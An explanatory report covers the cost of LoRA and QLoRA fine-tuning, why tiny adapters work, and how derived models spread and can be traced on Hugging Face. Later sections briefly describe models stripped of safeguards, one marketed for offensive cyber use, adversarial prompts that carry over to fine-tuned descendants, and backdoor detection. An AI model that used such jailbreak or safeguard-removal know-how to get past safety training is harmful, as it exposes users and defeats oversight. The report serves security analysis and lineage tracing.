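It is easy to assume that training 0.5% of the parameters takes 0.5% of the computation. In fact LoRA still needs about two thirds of it, because the frozen weights take part in every calculation. Thinking Machines derives the fraction by counting the work for a single matrix with *N* rows and *N* columns. For each token, full fine-tuning involves three operations, each of which takes *N*² multiplications and additions:

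1. multiplying the incoming numbers by *W* in the forward pass;
2. multiplying by *W* again in the backward pass, to work out how the loss depends on the incoming numbers;
3. calculating the gradient of *W* itself.

For each *N* × *N* weight matrix, full fine-tuning computes the layer's output, the gradient with respect to its input, and the gradient with respect to its weights. Each of these takes *N*² multiplications per token. LoRA skips only the third. It still needs the output to make a prediction, and it needs the input gradient because an adapter in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it, so the backward pass has to go through those layers to reach it. The adapter's own matrices, which have rank *r*, add 6*Nr* multiplications, so the total is 2*N*² + 6*Nr* instead of 3*N*². For *N* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, this is 67.4% of the computation for full fine-tuning.

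LoRA takes about 4 FLOP per parameter and token, compared with 6 under the earlier rule. This reduces the clinic's job from 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 4.9 × 10¹⁷. Gradient checkpointing repeats the forward pass, which adds back about 2 FLOP per parameter and token, so LoRA with checkpointing can take roughly as much arithmetic as fine-tuning the whole model without it.

LoRA often reduces training time by less than it reduces FLOP. The original LoRA paper reported a 25% speed-up on GPT-3. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) found that LoRA sometimes took longer than full fine-tuning in small-batch tests on an Nvidia A100. *LoRAFusion* (2025) traces much of the problem to memory traffic. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, but multiplying a layer's inputs by a rank-16 matrix takes only about 16 operations per byte fetched, so the processor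 mostly waits for data. In the adapted layers that *LoRAFusion* measured, multiplication by the original matrix accounted for almost all of the arithmetic but only about 60% of the running time.

For the clinic, however, the alternative to a somewhat slow LoRA run on its own card is no run at all.

### A run that cost about $15

In *FinLoRA*, Wang, Patel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on financial tasks, such as judging the tone of news headlines and finding the right accounting label for a figure in a company report. They rented four Nvidia A5000s, workstation cards with 24 GB of memory each. LoRA with rank 8 and the frozen weights stored in 8 bits took 14.9 hours, or 59.6 GPU-hours, and cost $15.50 at $0.26 per GPU-hour. A QLoRA version with rank 4 and 4-bit weights took 14.1 hours and cost $14.66.

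Measured memory use was 11.4 GB, so one card would probably have been enough for at least some of the tasks, with the other three used to finish sooner. The number of trained parameters, 4.72 million, is also low, and matches adding adapters to only the query, key and value matrices, three of the seven in each layer.

FinLoRA's documentation gives $15.50 as the cost of one fine-tuning run, but Wang and colleagues trained nine adapters with each method, one for each group of tasks, and do not specify whether the rented hours cover all nine. The whole project took 46 rounds of fine-tuning and 194 rounds of evaluation, so the total bill must have been higher. Whether the $15.50 covered one adapter or nine, it was a trivial cost for an organisation.

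Hosted fine-tuning cost much more in the same comparison. Wang and colleagues paid $162 to fine-tune Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and estimated $312 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These are different models, and the hosted price also covers the provider's work in running the service.

Renting a single card remains cheap. On 16 November 2026, Spheron, a company that rents out processors, charged $0.78 per hour for an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. At that rate, a ten-hour job would cost $7.80.

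### When one machine is not enough

Quantisation shrinks every model by about the same factor, so a large enough model still won't fit in the card's memory. In the table below, the LoRA and QLoRA columns give Unsloth's minimum memory requirements, and the full fine-tuning column assumes 16 bytes per parameter.

| Parameters | Full fine-tuning, before activations | LoRA (16-bit) | QLoRA (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
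| 8 billion | 128 GB | 22 GB | 6 GB |
| 32 billion | 512 GB | 76 GB | 26 GB |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 164 GB | 41 GB |
| 405 billion | 6,480 GB | 950 GB | 237 GB |

With QLoRA, a 32-billion-parameter model fits on one RTX 5090 and a 70-billion-parameter model on one H100. A model with 405 billion parameters needs several H100s.

The strongest open-weight models are larger still. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters. At 4.13 bits each, its weights take about 516 GB, which is more than six H100s can hold. With adapters and activations added, the practical minimum is a server with eight. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights alone would need 19 H100s. Both models are mixtures of experts, a design that saves computation but not memory. Each token may need different parameters, so all of them have to be available.

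At the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier, an eight-GPU server costs $16 an hour, which many organisations could afford. Running it is harder, because somebody has to divide the model among the GPUs, keep them supplied with data and restart the job when one of them fails.

Users can leave the hardware to a hosted fine-tuning service. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Thinking Machines' Tinker service allocates the hardware and recovers from errors automatically. Tinker trains LoRA adapters, with a default rank of 32, and does not offer full fine-tuning. Adapters also suit a provider with many customers. Because the original weights stay the same for everyone, a single server can hold one copy of the model and apply each customer's adapter to that customer's requests.

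Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists the following prices for November 2026. The last column shows the cost for the clinic's 15 million tokens, ignoring small differences in how each model splits text.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Price per million training tokens | Clinic's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.74 | $11 |
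| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.10 | $62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | $4.84 | $73 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $480 |

Thinking Machines prices mixtures of experts by their active parameters. As a result, training the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 costs only slightly more than training Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all 27 billion parameters for every token. Raising the limit on text length costs extra. For Kimi K2.6, the price rises from $4.84 at about 32,000 tokens to $15.40 at 128,000. Kimi K3.1 Pro is available only with a limit of 256,000.

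The clinic would pay less to fine-tune a small model by renting a processor itself, since half an hour on an H100 costs about $1. If the model has a trillion parameters, paying $73 means the clinic doesn't need a server or people who know how to run it.

Reinforcement learning costs more because the service also charges for the text the model generates. Generating the 640 million tokens in the earlier mathematics example and training on them would cost about $670 with Qwen3-8B and about $6,600 with Kimi K2.6, not counting the prompts.

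Thinking Machines dropped Tinker's waiting list when it added its first trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Anyone who signs up can now fine-tune a model of that size from a laptop.

For the clinic, the main drawback is that it would have to send its patient notes off-site. A customer who leaves the service can download the small adapter, but running a fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 independently still takes a server with enough memory for the original model's weights, which take up 500 GB or more. Thinking Machines also retires models at short notice by hospital standards. It withdrew Llama 3.1 8B in June 2026 and Kimi K2.5 in July, and customers can no longer train or run either on Tinker.

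## Why can so small a change alter what a model does?

The clinic's LoRA adapter has 42 million parameters, 0.5% of the number in the model it modifies. A separate language model of that size, trained only on the clinic's 5 million tokens, could not write a usable summary. The adapter works because the original model had already learned medical vocabulary, grammar and how to condense a text when it was pretrained. Fine-tuning mostly selects or redirects abilities the model already has.

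The strong form of this idea, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) reviews the evidence. A thousand examples have been enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well, LoRA trains under 1% of the parameters, and a careful prompt sometimes works without any training. Critics object that on many tasks a model keeps improving with much more fine-tuning, which would be surprising if it already had the ability.

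To make the dispute measurable, Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. A program that solves school mathematics from scratch would be very long, but one that can use a trained model's weights needs to add only an adapter, some training examples or a prompt. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information about the task that the model contains. Nobody can calculate the shortest length, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit. In tests on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong results on some tasks.

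The critics are partly right, however. When the starting model had only been pretrained, the programs that reached the best scores took up megabytes or even gigabytes, but after post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. Pretraining therefore makes it possible to elicit an ability, and post-training makes it easy. Someone who modifies a finished assistant benefits from both.

### 207 numbers and 355 million weights

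In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured how few trained values fine-tuning needs. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trained values that gets close to the result of full fine-tuning. They estimated it as follows.

1. Fine-tune the whole model in the ordinary way and record its score, for example 85%.
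2. Go back to the original weights, freeze them, and draw *d* random directions. Each direction is a fixed list that specifies how far every weight moves relative to the others.
3. Train only *d* numbers, one for each direction, which set how far to go along it.
4. Repeat with different values of *d*. The smallest one that reaches 90% of the full score, here 76.5%, is the estimate.

Suppose a model has three weights, (2, 5, 1), and fine-tuning can change them only by adding a multiple of (1, −2, 0.5). Fine-tuning then trains only one number, the multiple, but changes all three weights. If the multiple is 0.1, the new weights are (2.1, 4.8, 1.05).

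RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, can reach 90% of its full fine-tuning score on some tasks by training only a few hundred numbers, which set how far the parameters move along random directions. It took 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 to do this for pairs of questions. Well-chosen directions would probably require fewer numbers, but 90% is a lenient target for a yes-or-no task because random guessing gets about half the answers right.

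Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller model and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling, although the pretraining data included none of those tasks. Larger existing models also tended to need fewer adjustable numbers. Better pretraining therefore means a smaller adjustment is enough.

As with the random directions, training a few numbers in LoRA changes many weights, and even a rank-1 adapter can change every entry of a weight matrix.

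### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter can still be too small for what it has to learn. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models using adapters of ranks 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning, with the best learning rate found for each. On two sets of worked examples, one for instruction following and one for reasoning, high-rank adapters reduced the loss almost exactly as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first but fell behind as their progress slowed, and this happened sooner at lower ranks.

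The placement of the adapters mattered as well as their size. Adapters on the attention matrices alone, with 0.25 billion parameters, did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, with 0.24 billion. Large batches also hurt LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this after estimating how much information the training could provide. The model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, or about 320,000 attempts in all. Each was marked only right or wrong, which gives at most one bit of information, so the whole run could teach the model at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, and earlier research on synthetic data suggests that a network can store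 about 2 bits in each. At that rate, the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, almost 19 times the most the run could provide.

The true amount is lower, because the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. At one bit per attempt, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that made 5.3 million attempts in training, learned at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that result too. The one-bit limit applies to the usual form of reinforcement learning, which gives one score at the end of each answer. Other forms could extract more bits per attempt.

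Supervised fine-tuning supplies much more information. A typical loss is about 1 bit per token, so memorising a text takes at most about 1 bit for each of its tokens. The table applies that figure to two cases from earlier sections, using adapters for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training material | Upper limit on information | Capacity at 2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's notes, 5 million tokens | 5 million bits | 84 million bits at rank 16 |
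| Cantonese web text, 784 million tokens | 784 million bits | 84 million bits at rank 16, 16 billion in the whole model |

The clinic's adapter has more capacity than it needs. An adapter would need a rank of about 150 to store all the Cantonese text. A lower rank might be enough to learn the language, since that doesn't require memorising every page, but how much capacity it takes is an open question. The calculation still explains why LoRA is better suited to a new task or style than to a large body of new knowledge.

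### Thirteen trained parameters

If reinforcement learning conveys so little information, an adapter could be far smaller than rank 1 allows. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, an adapter that can have as few as one trained parameter.

TinyLoRA relies on a standard piece of mathematics, the singular value decomposition. It splits any matrix into a list of separate directions, each with a strength, called a singular value, that determines how much it contributes. For each weight matrix, TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest directions fixed and adds a recombination of them:

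*W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ*

*U*, *Σ* and *V* describe the two directions and their strengths, and each *P* is a small table of fixed random numbers. Only the *v*'s are trained. Many matrices can share the same *v*, which reduces the number of trained values to 13 for a model with over 7 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, these values take up 26 bytes.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems. Training just 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on separate test problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million.

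Their explanation is that a written solution contains much besides the method, such as its wording and layout, and supervised training doesn't separate the parts that matter from the rest. The model is trained to reproduce all of it, which is more than 13 numbers can store. A reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so the irrelevant features cancel out over many attempts.

They also trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested the model on six sets, including competition mathematics. The table shows the scores on four of these sets and the average across all six, in per cent.

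| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.1 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 38.8 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 40.4 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On these figures, training 13 parameters gives about two thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 gives 87%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each problem solved raises the score by more than three points.

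### Why the starting score is 76% in one place and 88% in another

Before further training, the model scores 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment and 88.2% in the table. Morris and colleagues took the table's top and bottom rows from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports those figures for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, but Morris and colleagues' table labels them as the Instruct version.

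In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested both versions under the same conditions. They scored each with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and with sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Instruct, first experiment of Morris and colleagues | 76% |
| Base, greedy, Zeng and colleagues | 88.2% |
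| Base, greedy, Kulkarni and colleagues | 88.0% |
| Base, sampled, Kulkarni and colleagues | 64.9% |
| Instruct, greedy, Kulkarni and colleagues | 91.7% |
| Instruct, sampled, Kulkarni and colleagues | 90.9% |

The same base weights score 23 points higher with greedy decoding than with sampling. Prompts, length limits and the rules for recognising an answer can also shift a score, and one of these may explain the 76%.

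The discrepancy matters because the untrained Instruct model already scores about 91% in the later test, the score attributed to training 13 parameters. It also scores 72% to 75% on MATH-500, compared with 74.6% in the 13-parameter row. If those runs did start from the Instruct version, much of the gain in the table is the difference between two starting models. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained up to 16 parameters of the Instruct version, its sampled GSM8K score rose by less than half a point. Their training problems were harder, so this does not exactly repeat the first experiment, but the jump from 76% to 91% is weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics.

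The results for the base version are more convincing, since the same team measured it before and after training. Reinforcement learning with 16 trained parameters raised its sampled score by 12.7 points on GSM8K and 14.3 on MATH-500. Its scores with greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most likely token, rose by only 0.5 and 3.7 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the sampled model more reliably give answers it could already give with greedy decoding.

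An even smaller change produced a larger gain in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Kulkarni and colleagues used a trial-and-error search to set two numbers, and the model's GSM8K score with greedy decoding rose by 27 points. The score rose partly because the model stopped repeating itself at the end of answers, which it had often done before.

### Do other models respond as strongly?

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Thinking Machines used a Llama model for its main reinforcement learning tests because Qwen's pretraining is known to include data that improves its performance in mathematics. In the 13-parameter study, Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85%. In general, Qwen needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama for the same result. Kulkarni and colleagues found that training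 up to four parameters improved Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models by at most 1.9 points.

Some of what a tiny adapter brings out of Qwen may therefore be memorized solutions, which weakens the claim that a model can learn to reason by training only 13 parameters. But the adapter's 26 bytes cannot contain those solutions either, so they must already have been in Qwen.

The method also works outside mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter, then used TinyLoRA to train a second copy of the model to imitate the result. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the copy kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy, and its changes compressed to about 1/15,000 of the size. The model was again a Qwen, with 4 billion parameters.

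### Where selection happens, and where it falls short

A model writes one token at a time, and at most points one continuation is far more likely than the rest. At a few points, two or more continuations are about equally likely, and the choice between them can determine the rest of the answer. Suppose two ways to begin a calculation have probabilities of 55% and 45%. A small adjustment that multiplies the odds of the second by 1.5 makes it the more likely one. The same adjustment would raise a continuation with a probability of 0.1% to only about 0.15%.

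*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has its effect mostly at such undecided points. An adapter with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the model, trained on 100 problems, matched the accuracy of four models trained with reinforcement learning.

Selection may not explain everything. If training only made existing good answers more likely, the original model should catch up when it gets enough attempts at each problem. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training all the parameters of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They counted a problem as solved if any of up to 128 attempts succeeded, and the trained model still led by 13 to 30 points. With training, the share of answers in which the model checked its work or went back to try another approach rose from almost none to about half. An answer that the original model would produce once in ten thousand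 attempts would not show up in 128, so the experiment cannot prove that the ability was new, but in practice a test of the original model would have missed it.

### Equal scores from different weights

Two derived models can do equally well on their intended task and still differ elsewhere. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) applied the singular value decomposition to models' weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strong directions already in each matrix. LoRA often added new strong directions unlike any of the old ones, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. These intruder dimensions faded at high ranks and were absent at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics.

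Intruder dimensions affect what the model forgets. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced their strength after training, the models recovered much of their ability to predict general text and lost very little on the new task. LoRA still usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. But LoRA models trained with different learning rates and scaling factors forgot very different amounts, some more than a fully fine-tuned model, even though their accuracy on the new task was nearly identical. Training on one task after another also made LoRA models accumulate intruder dimensions and forget more of the earlier tasks. The experiments used three older models, RoBERTa-base, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B, so the amounts may differ in current ones.

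These findings are compatible with those of Thinking Machines, which compared how well models learned the new task with the two methods. Safety tests usually measure other behavior, which the choice of method and settings can affect even when scores on the new task match.

### Measuring a change by what the model does

The clinic's adapter adds only 0.5% to the parameters, but neither that figure nor the size of the file shows that the original developer's test results are still almost entirely valid. If the clinic adds its finished adapter to the original weights, an 84 MB file becomes a 16 GB one, and the model behaves the same apart from rounding. Training a rank-1 adapter can make a model as good at math as full fine-tuning does, and two adapters of the same size can cause a model to forget very different amounts of what it learned before.

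Comparing the two models' outputs is more informative. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the models agree on every token's probability and grows as they disagree more. If the original gives two possible tokens 50% each and the derived model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

*RL's Razor* (2025) argues that this divergence, measured on the new task, determines how much a model forgets of its earlier skills, regardless of the training method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in that paper's experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker link across its own models and tasks, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. It notes that the evidence in *RL's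 Razor* came mostly from synthetic tasks.

The clinic could run both models on a few hundred of its notes and calculate the divergence in minutes. A low divergence would be mildly reassuring about general skills, but this comparison would not cover the requests that safety tests depend on. Narrow training also sometimes causes misbehaviour far outside its subject, so the clinic would also have to compare the models on material unrelated to patient notes.

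## Who modifies models now, and can the derived versions be counted and traced?

The clinic knows which model it started from, but hardly anyone else does. It never publishes its fine-tuned model, so no outside count can include it. Researchers can count only models uploaded to sharing sites, mainly Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security scan on 26 November 2026 covered 3,273,389 public model repositories there. A repository is an online folder that usually holds one model's files.

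### Companies, repackagers, hobbyists and researchers

Companies modify models to build products, as Cursor did with Kimi and Gnani.AI with an Nvidia model. Chip makers also modify models to show what their hardware can do. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, far more than any other company, and optimised many of the models for their own chips. These figures come from a Hugging Face report summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻. In the same period, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, quantised, converted to another format or adjusted for particular chips.

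Repackagers take a popular model, quantise it or convert it to another file format, and upload the result for others to run. They may do no training. Their work is common. Faisal reports 226,310 repositories in GGUF alone, a format people often use to run quantised models on personal computers.

Hobbyists began modifying models in large numbers after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes how thousands of volunteers made LoRA adapters and fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, often to imitate an artistic style.

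Researchers modify models to find out how they work. Kulkarni and colleagues could re-examine the 13-parameter result because anyone can download Qwen and train it. They could have done much less if Alibaba had offered the model only as a hosted chatbot.

The benefits are greatest where companies have little commercial reason to offer a service, as with the Cantonese project described earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives other examples from open AI more broadly. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Not all such projects start from an existing model. Hospitals and others with confidential records can also benefit by keeping their data in-house.

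### A family of 147 models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped how models on Hugging Face descend from one another. They collected the public data on all 1.86 million models then on the site, and later the full text of every model card. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent and the kind of modification, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees.

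One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. The other 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tunes. IBM's own test results therefore describe only one of the 147 models, and most of the others are at least two modifications away from it.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the descriptions that uploaders attach to their models, using the frequency of different terms as a rough measure of similarity between models. Models in the same family had more similar descriptions than models picked at random. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, so people who modify models tend to change the same things in the same direction. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in conflict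 with the original's terms, and the languages declared tended to narrow from many to English only.

Documentation also got shorter from parent to child, and more of it was copied from templates or generated automatically. Of all models, 67% had a model card, and the median card was about 238 words. Someone who picks a model several generations down may therefore find little about what its makers tested. These comparisons cover labels and text, so they do not show how similarly the models in a family behave.

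### Who supplies the versions people download

Most uploaded models have few users, so Longpre and colleagues studied downloads. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team had the site's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

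Download counts can overstate the use of old models, because some software downloads them automatically. One popular program for running language models, for example, downloads a small 2022 model during its routine tests. For many of their results, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

Trained annotators then examined the 200 most downloaded models of each week. These 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads. The table shows how the shares changed in this smaller group.

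| Share of downloads | 2022 and earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Models from individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Models from online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Models from universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Quantised models | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Models made with LoRA or similar methods | 0.7% | 8.8% |
| Merged models | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Models with training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 39.8% |

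The top four rows show what kind of organisation uploaded the model, and that organisation may have modified someone else's work. When a user downloads a quantised copy of a Qwen model from a repackager, researchers can credit the download to either the repackager or Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues used both methods in different parts of their study.

Repackagers now form a separate layer between original developers and users. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together received over 22% of downloads in the most recent year, counting only models created in that year. A user of such a copy runs weights that the original developer may never have tested. If the clinic fine-tunes one of these copies, its model is two modifications away from the one the developer tested.

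The fall in disclosure also makes it harder for the clinic to check whether its original model was trained on the public medical questions the clinic plans to use as a test. This matters because a model can score well on questions it has memorised. In 2025, models whose developers disclosed nothing about the training data made up 43.1% of downloads.

### Counts for 2026

The number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, or about 2,500 new repositories a day. Judging by the November scan, the rate has been slightly higher since then. Lambert and Brand (2026) identify only about 1,500 "mainline" open language models, from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, that much of the rest depends on.

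Alibaba's Qwen has the most descendants. Constellation Research quotes the following figures from Hugging Face's summer report:

- 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day;
- 82,506 derived from Google's models;
- 2.6 times fewer for Meta than for Qwen, or about 58,000, of which roughly 32,000 belong to the Llama family.

At that daily rate, more than a quarter of all Qwen derivatives appeared between January and July 2026. The third-largest source, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software and publishes quantised and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models. Many of the models made from Unsloth's copies therefore also descend from Qwen, but a count by immediate parent would not attribute them to it.

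According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba reports more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. That is about twice Hugging Face's count, possibly because Alibaba includes models on other websites or models without a declared parent. Given this gap, the Hugging Face figure is best read as a count of declared derivatives on one site.

Few of these models are downloaded often. In the same Hugging Face report, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. An auditor could in principle cover nearly all downloads by examining about 44,000 models. However, the download figures are uncertain. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in 2025, while the 2026 percentages imply only about 426,000, so the two reports must count downloads differently. Downloads are also a poor measure of exposure. One download by a hospital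 can affect thousands of patients, and a programmer may download the same model a dozen times and never use it.

### Models labelled as having no safeguards

Some people modify models to remove their safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels advertising this, such as "uncensored", in July 2026. That was about one in 450 of the public models then on the site. Uploaders choose the labels, so the figure leaves out unlabelled models. It may also count repackaged copies of the same model, and it does not show how many of the models answer harmful requests.

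Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards does not necessarily break this rule, because its maker may not have designed it for those purposes. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that the version's maker had marketed for offensive cyber operations. It left up other models from the same maker, including another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, and models from other uploaders that advertise a similar purpose. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and left the others.

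Specialists disagree about whether a platform should host such models at all. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks mass distribution adds to the risk. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says the result is only a model that answers questions. He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same investigation. Woodward partly agrees, since security professionals use unrestricted models to look for vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to explain how models refuse requests, would like a compromise that allows customisation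 without removing nearly every restriction.

Weidmann's claim about demand is hard to check because download counts don't measure why people download a model. Removing the labelled models would make them harder to find, but would not affect copies already downloaded or models that nobody labelled.

### Why descent matters when someone finds a flaw

A flaw in a model can carry over to the models made from it. Suppose a researcher finds a short piece of text that makes Granite 3.1 ignore its safety training. The text will probably work on the 13 quantised copies too, because they differ from IBM's model mainly by rounding. It might also work on the fine-tuned descendants, but someone would have to test that. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Tan and colleagues in which adversarial prompts developed on a pretrained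 model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models did.

Who needs to be warned about a flaw depends on which model was derived from which. A flaw in IBM's model could affect all 146 descendants, while a flaw that a modifier introduced in one of the five fine-tunes could affect only that model and its own descendants. A test that shows only that two models are related cannot distinguish these cases, because it does not show which model came first.

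Even a complete record of which models derive from which does not ensure that a warning reaches everyone who uses a derived model. IBM can publish a notice, but it has no relationship with somebody who quantised a fine-tune of a fine-tune of Granite. That person may know only the model they started from and have no reason to follow news about IBM's models. The clinic would be in a similar position if it downloaded its model from a repackager and forgot about the original. Because the clinic's model is private, someone who found the flaw could not look it up and contact the clinic.

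A lineage record is useful for more than finding inherited flaws. Ogawa and colleagues give the example of a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a particular model and receives only online access to the result. The company has reason to check that the contractor started from that model. Knowing the original model also helps with some safety checks. One method of detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, compares the derived weights with the original ones and works less well without them.

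### From labels to tests

The simplest lineage record is the parent tag on Hugging Face. It takes little effort to record and read, and a correct tag gives both the parent and the direction of descent. But the tag is optional, and Ogawa and colleagues point out that no mechanism checks it. An uploader may leave it out, name the wrong model or re-upload somebody else's work without it. Others have a motive to mislead. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers both a modifier who conceals a stolen parent and a developer who falsely claims that a successful model descends from their own. Cursor confirmed the parent of Composer 2 only after users had found traces of it.

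Ogawa and colleagues developed a test called TRACE-Edge that does not rely on the uploader. It works because fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples, and later descendants keep part of this increase. Suppose somebody fine-tunes an original model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. A tester who has all three models but doesn't know their order proceeds as follows.

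1. The tester runs mathematics and translation examples through each model and records the average log-probability of the correct answers.
2. For every ordered pair of models, the tester calculates how much the second improves on the first at each task.
3. Each pair gets a score: *largest improvement − the greater of (second-largest improvement, size of the largest decline)*.
4. A standard algorithm then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

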